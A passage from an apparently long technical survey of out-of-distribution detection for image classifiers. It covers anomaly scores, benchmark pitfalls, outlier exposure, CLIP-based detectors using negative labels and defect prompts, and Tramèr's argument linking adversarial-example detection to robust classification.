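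The best score also depended on how distant the unknown species was. Maximum logit was best up to six steps away, and ensemble disagreement was best for the most distant species. Nearest-neighbour distance was worst at both extremes. Ensemble disagreement can therefore be useful, despite the theoretical objection that it shrinks as the training set grows.

This study contains evidence both for and against the link with accuracy. Networks trained on species labels were more accurate than networks trained on genus, family or order, even when tested only on the broader group, and they also detected unknown birds better. However, Lang and colleagues also trained networks to identify the species while penalising features that reveal its broader group, so that the networks would rely on details peculiar to each species. For unknown birds from a known genus, this raised AUROC from 68.0% to 69.9%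 with almost no change in accuracy. A stronger penalty improved detection further but reduced accuracy, until the loss of accuracy began to hurt detection too.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that more accurate classifiers were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs on small datasets but worse on large ones. They compared only a few training methods, so the reversal may be due to those methods. Still, it makes accuracy an unreliable guide when choosing between large networks.

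### The invisible gorilla effect

In these tests an unknown object replaces the known one. A photograph can also contain a known object together with something unexpected, such as a doctor's ink mark beside a skin lesion. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that such marks are often easier to detect when they resemble the object the classifier looks for. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts. Many failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

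Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was about 6 points lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. They then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers. With these, the score detected dark squares better, by about 4 points. The squares were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the classifiers had learned.

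They then tested 40 detectors on photographs of skin lesions with ink marks or colour charts, and of industrial parts with ink marks. For the lesions, they compared marks close to the lesions' reddish colour with marks in dissimilar colours such as green and black. AUROC was lower for the dissimilar colours, by an average of 7.1 points for methods based on hidden features and 1.5 points for methods based on the classifier's output. Digitally recolouring the charts produced similar drops, so the difference wasn't just due to which images happened to contain which colour.

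The smaller drop doesn't make the output-based methods better. On the colour charts, the best feature-based method reached an AUROC of 97%, and no output-based method exceeded 77%. That is what the familiarity hypothesis would suggest, since the lesion is still visible and still activates its usual features. (Anthony and colleagues reported each method at its best setting, which a user couldn't have known in advance.)

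They attribute the effect to how feature-based methods treat variation. The training images already varied along the directions in feature space that were most sensitive to the marks' colour. Methods such as Mahalanobis give little weight to directions with high variance, so a large colour shift can have a small effect on the score. This can't be the whole explanation, because some detectors that don't use the classifier, including Deep SVDD, showed similar drops.

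Anthony and colleagues tried two remedies. Randomly changing colours during training helped some methods and harmed others, and strong changes lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions from the feature vectors worked more consistently. Directions identified on images with colour charts could be removed to narrow the gap on images with ink too, but finding them requires examples of marks in different colours.

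### How test sets change the rankings

As with tables of measurements, the choice of test data can determine which detector scores best. OpenOOD, a benchmark with fixed datasets and code, therefore reports results for near and far unknowns separately. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain other everyday objects. The far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. A method can get a high overall average from the far sets while barely improving on the near ones, which matter more for tasks such as finding raccoon dogs among foxes.

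The unfamiliar set may also contain known classes. Suppose foxes are a known class and 20% of the "unknown" test photographs show them. A perfect detector would rank the other 80% above every familiar photograph but could only rank the foxes at random among the familiar ones, so its AUROC would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. If the unknown set came from a different make of camera, a worse detector that responded only to the camera could score 100%. Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein built NINCO ("no ImageNet class objects", 2023) to avoid this problem in tests of ImageNet classifiers.

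The camera example also involves mixed shifts. When researchers test an ImageNet classifier on scenes from the Places dataset, both the classes and the general look of the images change, so they can't tell from a good score which change the detector responded to. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky published ImageNet-OOD in 2024 to test new classes with less change in appearance.

Wang and colleagues tested the two shifts separately. They used images from a larger version of ImageNet for new classes, and corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of known classes for changes in appearance. On the new classes, maximum logit and softmax probability scored almost the same, at 80.3% and 80.2% on the easier set and 75.1% and 75.0% on the harder one. On the renditions, maximum logit scored 86.7%, compared with 80.5% for softmax probability. Its advantage on this benchmark therefore came mainly from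 flagging known classes that looked different. The biologist may not want such images flagged if the classifier can still recognise a deer in fog.

Pretraining can also make a test too easy. ImageNet includes 269 classes of wild animals that may overlap with the species on iNaturalist. A network pretrained on ImageNet may already have learned features for a species that the experimenter calls unknown. Lang and colleagues therefore trained all their networks from scratch.

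### Comparing methods across fields

Wang and colleagues also ran methods from OOD detection and open-set recognition on both fields' tests. They trained the same network type with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and six other datasets as the unfamiliar data, then on four tests with held-out classes. These are some of the average AUROCs, in per cent:

| Method | Unfamiliar datasets | Held-out classes |
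|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 93.4 | 88.9 |
| Maximum logit | 94.4 | 90.3 |
| Energy | 94.5 | 90.3 |
| Energy with ReAct | 93.5 | 90.1 |
| Generalized ODIN | 97.2 | 86.2 |
| ARPL+CS training, maximum logit | 95.1 | 92.3 |
| Outlier exposure, maximum logit | 98.6 | 93.6 |

ARPL+CS, from open-set recognition, trains the network to keep known classes away from artificially generated unknowns. Outlier exposure, from OOD detection, trains it on real images from outside the known classes. Both improved detection of images from other datasets and from held-out classes, and Wang and colleagues report a strong overall correlation between results on the two kinds of test. The exception is Generalized ODIN, which replaces each logit with a ratio of two learned functions. Among the methods in the table that use neither kind of training, it was the best on other datasets and the worst on held-out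 classes. ReAct, which had greatly improved the energy score on an ImageNet network, brought no gain here. Wang and colleagues suspect that it adds little when the classifier is already well trained.

*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) used OpenOOD to compare the usual classification loss with three other training objectives. One pulls images towards a prototype of their class, one compares distances within groups of three images, and one optimises the ranking of scores. The usual loss gave the most consistent AUROC on near and far unknowns, although the alternatives were competitive in some settings. Each objective had its own anomaly score, so the study compares pairs of objective and score. It tested only ResNet-18, a small network by current standards.

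Outlier detectors from data mining transfer less reliably. Isolation forest and local outlier factor can take deep feature vectors as input, and Garrepalli included both in his study of open-set detection. He concluded that both the features and the scores needed improvement. For unknown birds from a known genus, Lang and colleagues' ensembles reached 64.1% with nearest-neighbour distance and 70.1% with maximum logit. But nearest-neighbour distance works very well in PatchCore, which finds defects in factory parts, and distance-based methods were also the stronger group on the colour charts.

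The choice of layer probably explains part of this difference. Wang and colleagues recorded the strongest activations at four stages of a network trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. Images of the other six classes looked much like familiar ones in the early stages and differed only later. Images of house numbers differed clearly in the early stages but looked more familiar near the end. A scratch or an odd texture is still visible in the middle layers that PatchCore uses, but a detector that uses only the last layer has only the information the classifier kept to tell its own classes apart.

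## Training on examples or descriptions of the unknown

Training a classifier to separate foxes from badgers does little to preserve features that would identify a raccoon dog. Adding images of other things to the training data makes the classifier more likely to keep such features. With a model that compares images with text, the user can instead describe the other things in words. Both approaches assume what unfamiliar inputs will look like instead of searching for a better anomaly score.

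### Outlier exposure

In outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues train a classifier on its usual labelled images and on an auxiliary set of images from outside the known classes. The loss is

E[−log p_y(x)] + λ E[−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)]

where x is a familiar image with label y, x′ is an auxiliary outlier, and p_k is the softmax probability of class k out of K. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is smallest when the outlier's probability is spread evenly over the classes. With three classes, an outlier with probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) contributes 3.08 to this term, and one with equal probabilities contributes 1.10. The weight λ was 0.5 for images. The anomaly score is still the negative of the top softmax probability, but training has now lowered that probability for the outliers.

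Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers this way and tested them on several other kinds of unfamiliar image. The results, in per cent, were:

| Familiar data | AUROC before | AUROC after | Familiar images flagged (FPR95) before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5 | 90.6 | 63.5 | 28.2 |

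Training on outliers also works without class labels. Like the models that Nalisnick and colleagues tested, a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, so its AUROC for detecting them was only 15.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues then penalised the model whenever a training outlier's likelihood was not at least a set margin below a familiar image's. AUROC on house numbers rose to 75.8%, although the training outliers were ordinary web images.

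### Which outliers help

The extra term acts only on the outliers in the training set, so whether the top probability also falls for a raccoon dog depends on what the network learned from them. Using familiar images with added Gaussian noise as the outliers did not help the network detect other kinds, because it memorised the noise pattern. Artificial images from a generative network raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%, while real images raised it to 97.2%.

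The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUPR of 78.5% with ten classes of outliers, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty. The outliers also had to be close enough to the familiar data. If the biologist took hers from a website of studio portraits, the classifier could reduce its loss by recognising studio lighting, without learning anything about animals.

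Researchers disagree about whether the outliers used in training must resemble those encountered later. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that they need not, because a house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs became better at detecting emojis. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues write in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) that performance degrades when the training outliers don't resemble the later ones. Li, Lu and colleagues made a similar objection to training an "anything else" class.

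The size of the auxiliary set may explain part of the disagreement. The set used for the CIFAR classifiers came from a collection of 80 million small web images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the images that also appear in CIFAR, but other photographs of the same kinds of object probably remained. A collection this varied probably contains something similar to most test images, so good results with it can't show that resemblance is unimportant. A user with a small or specialised set of outliers has less reason to expect the same gain.

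### Synthetic outliers

When no suitable outliers exist, a designer can make them. Lu and colleagues describe methods that mix familiar images, generate new ones or sample points from sparse regions of feature space. VOS, one of the best-known methods, fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each known class and draws artificial outliers from its low-density edges.

The street-scene work by Ilyas and colleagues concerns object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them. An ordinary detector learns to treat everything without a label as background, so it may draw no box at all around a sofa on the road. No anomaly score can help then, because there is no box to score. Their method creates labelled outliers in four steps:

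1. Ask ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street. It supplied 90 kinds, including animals and household items.
2. Use Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to paint one of them over an existing object or onto free road.
3. Check the result with Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text names. If the generator painted another car where it should have painted a penguin, restore the original. If it painted nothing recognisable, discard the box.
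4. Fine-tune an object detector on the edited scenes, with one extra class for all the outliers.

The step that restores the original objects matters because the generator redrew 1,307 cars as cars. Labelling those as outliers lowered the detector's average precision on cars from 54.7% to 51.0%. (Average precision is high when a detector finds most objects, places its boxes accurately and raises few false alarms.)

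On RoadObstacle, a test set of real objects on roads, the detector fine-tuned with synthetic outliers found 474 of 557 obstacles. The same type of detector without them found 142, even when any box it drew counted as a success, and VOS found 16. False detections rose from 144 without the outliers to 471 with them. Average precision on the known classes fell by about two percentage points, mostly among rare classes such as bicycles.

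Twenty of the 90 kinds of outlier in the training data also occur in the test sets, so Ilyas and colleagues retrained the detector without them. On RoadObstacle, average precision fell from 48.7% to 47.2%. Removing twenty kinds that do not occur in the tests instead lowered it to 48.3%. With Grounding DINO as the detector, and on another test set, removing the absent kinds did slightly more harm than removing the overlapping ones. The detector therefore doesn't need to have been trained on a particular object to detect it. The setting seems to matter more, since results were much worse on RoadAnomaly. Its images come from the web and include flocks of sheep, whereas the edited training scenes are views from a vehicle with at most three outliers.

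Synthetic outliers are not always necessary. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, measure the Mahalanobis distance of the features inside each box and rank it only against familiar boxes that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the image border. The method uses no outliers or extra training, and they report AUROCs between 91.5% and 97.5% on four pairs of datasets. They also cite an analysis in which most of VOS's advantage disappeared when the known and unknown objects came from the same dataset. But their method can only judge boxes that the detector has already drawn, so it would not recover the missed sofa.

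### A few labelled anomalies

Data miners more often have a few real anomalies than a large collection of substitutes for them. A bank may have millions of unchecked payments and twenty confirmed frauds. An ordinary classifier trained on this data could learn what the twenty frauds have in common and classify a new kind of fraud as normal.

Deep SAD, which Ruff and another group of colleagues introduced in 2019, adds the labelled anomalies to Deep SVDD instead. For n unlabelled rows xᵢ and m labelled anomalies zⱼ, its main terms are

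(1/(n + m)) [Σ ‖φ_ω(xᵢ) − c‖² + η Σ 1/‖φ_ω(zⱼ) − c‖²]

Training pulls ordinary payments towards the centre c and pushes confirmed frauds away from it. A fraud at a squared distance of 0.25 contributes 4η to the loss, while one at a squared distance of 4 contributes only 0.25η. Because the score is the distance from c, a new kind of fraud can score highly without resembling any of the twenty confirmed frauds. It may also land near the centre, particularly if it differs from normal payments in a way the confirmed frauds did not. The confirmed frauds are also a biased sample, because they are only the ones investigators caught.

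### Describing the unknown in words

CLIP offers another source of information about unfamiliar inputs. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained on image-text pairs from the web so that each image's vector lies close to its caption's vector. To classify a photograph without collecting any training images, the user encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a fox" for each class and picks the phrase whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's.

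MCM, an early detector of this kind, applies softmax to these similarities and flags an image if the top probability is low. It has the same weakness as any softmax over a closed list. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, lengthen the list with thousands of "negative labels", words for things other than the known classes. With their score reversed so that higher means less familiar, the method, NegLabel, computes

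s(x) = Σ_j exp(cos(h, ẽ_j)/τ) / [Σ_i exp(cos(h, e_i)/τ) + Σ_j exp(cos(h, ẽ_j)/τ)]

Here h is the image's vector, e_i is the vector of known label i, ẽ_j is the vector of negative label j, and τ is 0.01. CLIP's similarities differ little, typically about 0.3 for a matching pair and 0.1 for a mismatched one, and the small τ magnifies the differences. If an image has a similarity of 0.25 to one known label and 0.27 to one negative label, and the other labels contribute negligibly, s is 0.88.

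NegLabel chooses its negative labels from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database, keeping the 10,000 least similar to the known labels. It splits them into 100 groups, computes s for each group and averages the results. One accidental match can therefore change the final score by at most 0.01, so an unfamiliar image needs matches in many groups to score highly.

Jiang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why having many labels helps. Suppose each negative label matches a familiar image with probability 0.01 and an unfamiliar one with probability 0.02. With 1,000 independent labels, the expected numbers of matches are 10 and 20, with standard deviations of about 3 and 4. With 10,000 labels, they are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14, so the two groups overlap far less. In practice, the supply of useful words is limited. With ImageNet as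 the familiar data, AUROC rose from 91.6% with 1,000 labels to 94.2% with 10,000, then fell to 92.7% with 50,000.

MCM scored 90.8% on the same test. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, NegLabel accepted 25% of unfamiliar ones on average, and MCM accepted 44%. NegLabel's rate ranged from 2% on iNaturalist's photographs of nature to 44% on textures. WordNet contains many plant names, so some negative labels may have described the iNaturalist images directly.

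Words close to the known labels are most likely to be left out, even when they would be useful. For a classifier of foxes and badgers, the list may lack "raccoon", which would be the most useful word for detecting a raccoon dog. Some words that are too close can still be included. NegLabel uses the 5th percentile of a candidate's distances to the known labels, so with 1,000 known classes a word can be nearly identical to several of them and still qualify. *NegRefine* (2025) gives the example of "blue-eyed African daisy" as a negative label when "daisy" is a known class. CLIP tends to score the more specific phrase higher, so this label can cause a false alarm on a daisy.

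Among newer methods, *TINS* (2026) selects the words farthest from images of the known classes rather than from the class names, and *NegAS* (2026) uses a language model to generate candidate words.

### Text prompts for defects

In a factory, the known and unknown categories are two states of the same object. Jeong, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *WinCLIP*, describe both states in words. They combine phrases such as "flawless bottle" and "damaged bottle" with templates such as "a photo of a … for visual inspection", then average the text vectors for each state. If a and b are the image's similarities to the anomalous and normal averages, the anomaly score is

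exp(a/τ) / (exp(a/τ) + exp(b/τ))

Using only the normal description worked much worse. Descriptions can also resolve cases that normal images leave ambiguous. For example, a hole is a fault in most clothes but not in deliberately distressed ones.

CLIP's vector describes a whole image, so a small scratch may barely affect it. WinCLIP therefore also encodes small overlapping windows, scores each one against the text and takes the harmonic mean of the scores at each pixel. The harmonic mean favours "normal". For example, scores of 0.1 and 0.9 combine to 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5.

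On MVTec AD, WinCLIP reached an AUROC of 91.8% for whole images without using any normal images, compared with 99.1% for PatchCore, which used a full training set. WinCLIP's AUROC for locating defects was 85.1%, which rose to 95.2% when Jeong and colleagues added one normal image for comparison. Detecting some faults requires such an image. For example, one defect in MVTec AD is a metal nut lying upside down, which no general description of damage covers. Newer language models can also explain a defect by describing it in sentences.

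### When the user's list marks the boundary

Under the definition Miyai and colleagues describe, what counts as OOD for a detector built on CLIP depends on the user's list of classes. The biologist can therefore make the raccoon dog familiar by adding its name to the list, without retraining. *Reflexive Guidance* (2024) applies the same rule to models that answer questions about images. The user gives the model a list of classes, and the detector takes the predicted class and its confidence from the model's written answer.

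Under this definition, whether the input is on the list and whether the model can recognise it are separate questions, though they used to have the same answer. For example, adding a rare beetle's name puts the beetle on the list, but CLIP may still confuse it with other beetles.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models recognise OOD objects, not whether they can tell that the objects are unusual. Lin, Bai and colleagues argue that nobody can list the categories a web-trained model has learned, so they call an object OOD if it is incidental to its scene or has an unusual form. The fox lying on its back therefore qualifies, although foxes are common. They used CLIP-like models to find objects that matched their names poorly, had people check the selection, and put about 40,000 yes-or-no questions to ten vision-language models. Performance fell even for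 common categories, though some decline was to be expected because the selection favours images that are difficult for similar models.

### Recent results and leakage

Ilyas and colleagues tested in 2026 whether a vision-language detector still benefits from training on outliers. Prompted with text alone, Grounding DINO had an average precision of 48.3% on RoadObstacle and 19.5% on RoadAnomaly. Fine-tuning it on the synthetic outliers raised these to 54.3% and 29.3%. Naming the extra class "anomaly" instead of "OOD" raised the result on RoadAnomaly from 21.4% to 26.9%, but lowered the result on another test set by 1.7 points. The improvement on RoadAnomaly was probably because the text encoder had no useful representation of the abbreviation.

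Pretraining can inflate such scores, as it can for networks pretrained on ImageNet, and web-scale training data may include the test images. Lin and colleagues point out that most vision-language models are closed or released with only their parameters, so outsiders can't inspect the training data.

Information about the unknown classes can also leak through text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, observe that often only the images are unknown, because the method already has the class names. An early version of outlier exposure for CLIP supplied the names of the unfamiliar test classes. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), one detector prompts a language model for likely outliers, using different prompts for tests with distant unknowns and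 tests with similar ones. The biologist would have to choose a prompt without knowing whether the unfamiliar animals passing her camera will resemble the known ones.

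## Detecting adversarial examples

Of the biologist's four photographs, only the altered badger is an attack on her classifier. Researchers who study such attacks limit how far the altered image x̂ may lie from the original x. This limit is the perturbation bound,

d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

where d measures the distance between two images. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, two distances are common:

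- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. With ε = 8/255, a pixel with a brightness of 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and the attacker may change every pixel by that much.
- The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can change one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3 steps each.

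The bound is meant to ensure that the picture still shows a badger, which it can't do if it is too large. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives the example of a detector for handwritten digits tested with an ℓ2 bound of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so the attacker could often swap one digit for another.

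Ordinary classifiers fail at much smaller distances. An early version of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers under attack, lists an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.00% after an attack with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255.

### Altered images as anomalies

Making classifiers robust proved difficult, and detecting the altered images looked easier. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that these images come from a different distribution than the original data, which would make them anomalies. Their statistical test needed 10 to 100 inputs to recognise that a set contained adversarial examples. A classifier has to judge inputs one at a time, so they also trained a model with an extra output for adversarial inputs. It either detected more than 80% of them or forced the attacker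 to increase the alteration by more than 150%.

If altered images are anomalies, one score might catch both them and images of unknown classes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed such a score, based on the Mahalanobis distance from an image's features to the nearest class mean. Their full method extends the simple version described earlier:

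1. Compute the class means and the covariance matrix at the end of every block of the network, since earlier layers often separate abnormal images better than the last one.
2. At each block, change the input slightly in the direction that brings it closer to its nearest class, then measure the distance again. In their experiments this made familiar and unfamiliar images easier to separate.
3. Add up the distances, with a weight for each block. A logistic regression learns the weights from a small set of normal and abnormal images.

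With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, these additions raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 93.9% to 99.1%. Lee and colleagues then tested the same network on images from four attack methods. FGSM is the simplest of the four. They learned the weights either from the attack they were testing or from FGSM alone, with these AUROCs, in per cent:

| Attack method | Weights learned from the same attack | Weights learned from FGSM |
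|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| BIM | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| DeepFool | 91.6 | 78.1 |
| CW | 95.8 | 93.9 |

The weights carried over well to two of the other attacks and poorly to DeepFool. Lee and colleagues also used weights learned from FGSM to detect unknown classes, which would spare the user from collecting unfamiliar images. The AUROC on house numbers then fell from 99.1% to 95.5% for the CIFAR-10 network, and from 98.4% to 84.4% for one trained on CIFAR-100. The same formula can therefore detect both adversarial examples and unknown classes, but the best weights for one task may work badly for the other.

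### What an opponent changes

All these figures come from images that the experimenters made with methods they had chosen in advance. A real attacker can use any image within the bound, including one chosen because the detector accepts it. With an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so there are up to 10^3,780 candidates around a single photograph. A detector that rejects nearly all of them still fails if the attacker finds one that it accepts as a fox.

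A fixed test set gives reasonable evidence of how well a detector handles unfamiliar inputs such as raccoon dogs, because they don't change in response to the detector. Statistical guarantees on alarm rates also assume that no one is trying to evade the detector. Many published detectors of adversarial examples failed once attackers designed inputs to evade them.

Standard tests for OOD detectors don't fill this gap. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) points out that benchmarks such as OpenOOD cover only natural shifts and corruptions. It also describes a different attack, in which someone alters an unfamiliar image so that the detector misses it. For the biologist, that would be a photo of a raccoon dog edited to pass as a fox.

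A useful measure has to consider the worst image within the bound. Tramèr defines one for a classifier that can also answer "reject", which he calls a detector. The detector is robust on a badger photograph x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It labels x itself "badger".
- It answers "badger" or "reject" for every image within distance ε of x.

Without the first condition, a detector that rejected everything would be perfectly robust. To be robust, a classifier that cannot reject inputs must answer "badger" for every image within the bound. In both cases, robust accuracy is the share of photographs on which the system is robust.

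Tramèr proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, letting a classifier reject altered images at most doubles the size of the alterations it can withstand. This is a smaller gain than one might expect, because rejecting an altered image of a badger seems much easier than recognising the badger.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a detector is robust on x at distance ε. Tramèr builds from it a classifier that is robust on x at distance ε/2. Given an image x̂, the classifier works as follows:

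1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts the image, output its label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, output a label at random.

Let x̂ be an altered image of a badger within ε/2 of the original x. If the detector accepts x̂, the label must be "badger", because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.

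The search may find some other accepted image x′ first. By the triangle inequality,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also within the distance at which the detector is robust. The detector can only answer "badger" or "reject" there, and it did not reject x′, so the label is right whichever accepted image the search finds.

A one-dimensional example shows why the distance has to be halved. Let the original photograph be at 0 and ε be 8. The detector labels points from −1 to 1 "badger", rejects all others up to a distance of 8, and labels points from 9 onwards "fox". An attacker moves the photograph to 4, where the detector rejects it. The search covers points within 4 units of the altered photograph, from 0 to 8, and the detector accepts only those from 0 to 1, all labelled "badger". A search within 6 units would extend to 10 and could return "fox".

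The same argument applies to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in each group of three but can correct only one.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

Conversely, a classifier that is robust on x at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust on x at distance ε. The detector runs the classifier on an image x̂, then searches everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise it outputs the classifier's label for x̂.

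The detector accepts the original badger image x because the classifier labels every image within ε/2 of it "badger". If the detector also accepted an altered image x̂ within ε of x and labeled it "fox", the classifier would have to label every image within ε/2 of x̂ "fox", including the midpoint (x + x̂)/2. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it "badger". This is a contradiction, so the detector must either reject x̂ or label it "badger".

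Tramèr states both results for any metric. The first needs only the triangle inequality, but the second also needs a point halfway between the two images, which exists under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances but not under every metric.

Neither argument covers an adversarial patch, such as a printed sticker beside the badger. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and that measure doesn't obey the triangle inequality. One sticker at the top left and another at the bottom right are two small changes, but no single small patch can make both.

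The second construction also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Its detector rejects an unaltered image whenever the search finds another label nearby, so its accuracy on such images falls to the classifier's *robust* accuracy. The first construction avoids this loss, because its classifier is at least as accurate on unaltered images as the detector it came from.

### Why nobody runs the search

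For ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 values has up to nine possible levels, so an exhaustive search could require running the network about 10^2,931 times for one photograph. Faster searches follow the slope of the network's output and can stop before reaching their target. Such a failure produces a random label in the first construction and lets an altered image through in the second.

Certified classifiers partly avoid this problem. They come with a procedure that can prove that an image's label stays the same for every perturbation within the bound, so a detector can reject any image for which the proof fails. The proof sometimes fails for safe images, so the detector rejects some of them unnecessarily.

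Certified methods also provide a check on the theory, since their robust accuracies are mathematically proven. Tramèr compares a certified classifier with a certified detector on CIFAR-10. The classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% against perturbations of 4/255, and the detector had 37% at 8/255. The classifier had 33% at 8/255, and the detector had 32% at 16/255. The accuracies in each pair are similar, roughly as the factor of two predicts.

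### What a detection claim implies

The reductions are still useful for judging published results. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, a classifier built from it would have 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Researchers have tested robust classifiers far more thoroughly than detectors, so they can compare this implied accuracy with that of the best known classifier.

Many papers give only error rates for their detectors. In those cases, Tramèr uses

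robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate + classification error)

which may count the same image twice and so tends to understate the claim. One detector for CIFAR-10 wrongly rejected 20% of unaltered images and missed 19% of altered ones at an ℓ2 distance of 4, and its classifier mislabelled 5% of unaltered images. Its robust accuracy would be at least 56%, which implies a classifier with 56% at a distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%. An AUROC on its own gives no useful bound of this kind.

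He applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier well beyond the best then known. These are three of the 12, with robust accuracies in per cent:

| Detector | Data | ℓ∞ distance ε | Detector's implied accuracy at ε | Best classifier then known at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 | 98 | 94 |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81 | 59 |
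| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 | 76 | 30 |

Lee and colleagues reported results for four attack methods and did not measure the worst case. The 81% figure assumes that those results hold against every attack within the bound, and Tramèr's comparison makes that hard to believe.

The comparison doesn't prove that any detector is broken, because the implied classifier would be impossibly slow, and unlimited computing time might make robust classification easier. Tramèr doubts that it would. Networks trained on adversarial examples can already reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images, so they seem to lack data rather than computing power. His construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and it uses the extra computation only when classifying a new image. He acknowledges that the question is open. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) have since begun to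 study the two kinds of defence theoretically, using ideas from cryptography, in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*.

### How robust classifiers are now

The main way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the results of 186 robust models from RobustBench, which tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The most robust model on each of its four leaderboards had these accuracies, in per cent:

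| Data and bound | Unaltered images | Under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 |

All four use *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modifies a network after training. It replaces a feature's activation with the feature's mean if the two differ by less than a threshold, and leaves other activations unchanged. With a mean of 2 and a threshold of 0.5, an activation of 2.3 becomes 2, while 3.1 stays the same. This removes some of the small changes that an attacker could combine across many features.

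In late 2020 the best result on the first of these leaderboards was 65.9%, so the best robust accuracy rose by about nine points in four years. The newest model Bunzel found on RobustBench dates from 2024, and stronger ones may exist elsewhere. AutoAttack can miss alterations that would fool a model, so the true robust accuracies may be lower than reported.

Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Bunzel compared robust and ordinary models of exactly the same architecture where published figures allowed it. Under the ℓ∞ bounds in the table, the robust models' accuracy on unaltered images was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. This trade-off can also apply to detectors, since Tramèr's reduction extends to them an earlier proof that, for some tasks, high accuracy on unaltered inputs rules out high robust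 accuracy.

With these figures, a claimed robust accuracy above 75% at 16/255 for a new CIFAR-10 detector implies a classifier better than any on the leaderboard. The results of Lee and colleagues would still imply a record, because a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255 has at least 81% at 8/255, where the best on the leaderboard has 75.3%. The corresponding threshold for an ImageNet detector is 62% at 8/255.

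## Setting the alarm threshold

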